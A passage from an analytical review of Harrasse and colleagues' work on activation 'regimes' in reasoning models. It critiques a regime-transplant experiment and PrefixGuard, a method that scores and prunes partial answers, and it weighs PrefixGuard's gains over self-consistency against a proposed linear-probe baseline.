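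The choice of target also weakens the link to reasoning. The procedure picks the most probable next regime, and the two reasoning models stay in their current regime about 80% of the time, so the target is usually the regime the base model already occupies. The push mostly reinforces one rule of motion and seldom leads the base model through a sequence of regimes. Reversing the direction, or using rules fitted to the base model, would help show which part of the transplanted dynamics mattered.

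### Pruning unpromising answers

Regimes could be useful for predicting mistakes even if they do not cause them. Harrasse and colleagues used known correct and incorrect traces to give each regime $s$ a value $V(s)$, which is negative if the regime occurs more in failures. The detour score of a trace with $T$ sentences is the share of them in such regimes:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[V(s_t) < 0].$$

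PrefixGuard starts four answers and stops each after a quarter of the allowed tokens. It scores these partial answers with a fixed combination of the detour score, the probability and value of their transitions, and a quality measure from the encoder. It then finishes the highest-scoring one and adds some new attempts before choosing a final answer.

PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which generates several answers and picks the most common, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points and the largest was 12.5. If the two methods were equally good and the combinations independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the combinations share models and a scoring rule, and each covers only 18 to 50 problems. Still, the result suggests that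 activations early in a trace help predict whether the answer will be correct.

That conclusion is weaker than the claim that regimes exist, because any reasonable division of activation space into regions would pick out some risky ones even if the chance of failure varied smoothly across the space. PrefixGuard also learned from correct and incorrect traces, which self-consistency does not use. PrefixGuard's score combines regime-based terms with others, and Harrasse and colleagues do not report results without the regime terms.

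A direct test would replace the regimes in PrefixGuard with a linear probe, trained on the same traces to predict success from the activations, and leave everything else unchanged. If the probe did as well, PrefixGuard's gains would be no reason to prefer regimes to a continuous measure of risk. The regimes would pass this predictive test if they did better than the probe on new problems.
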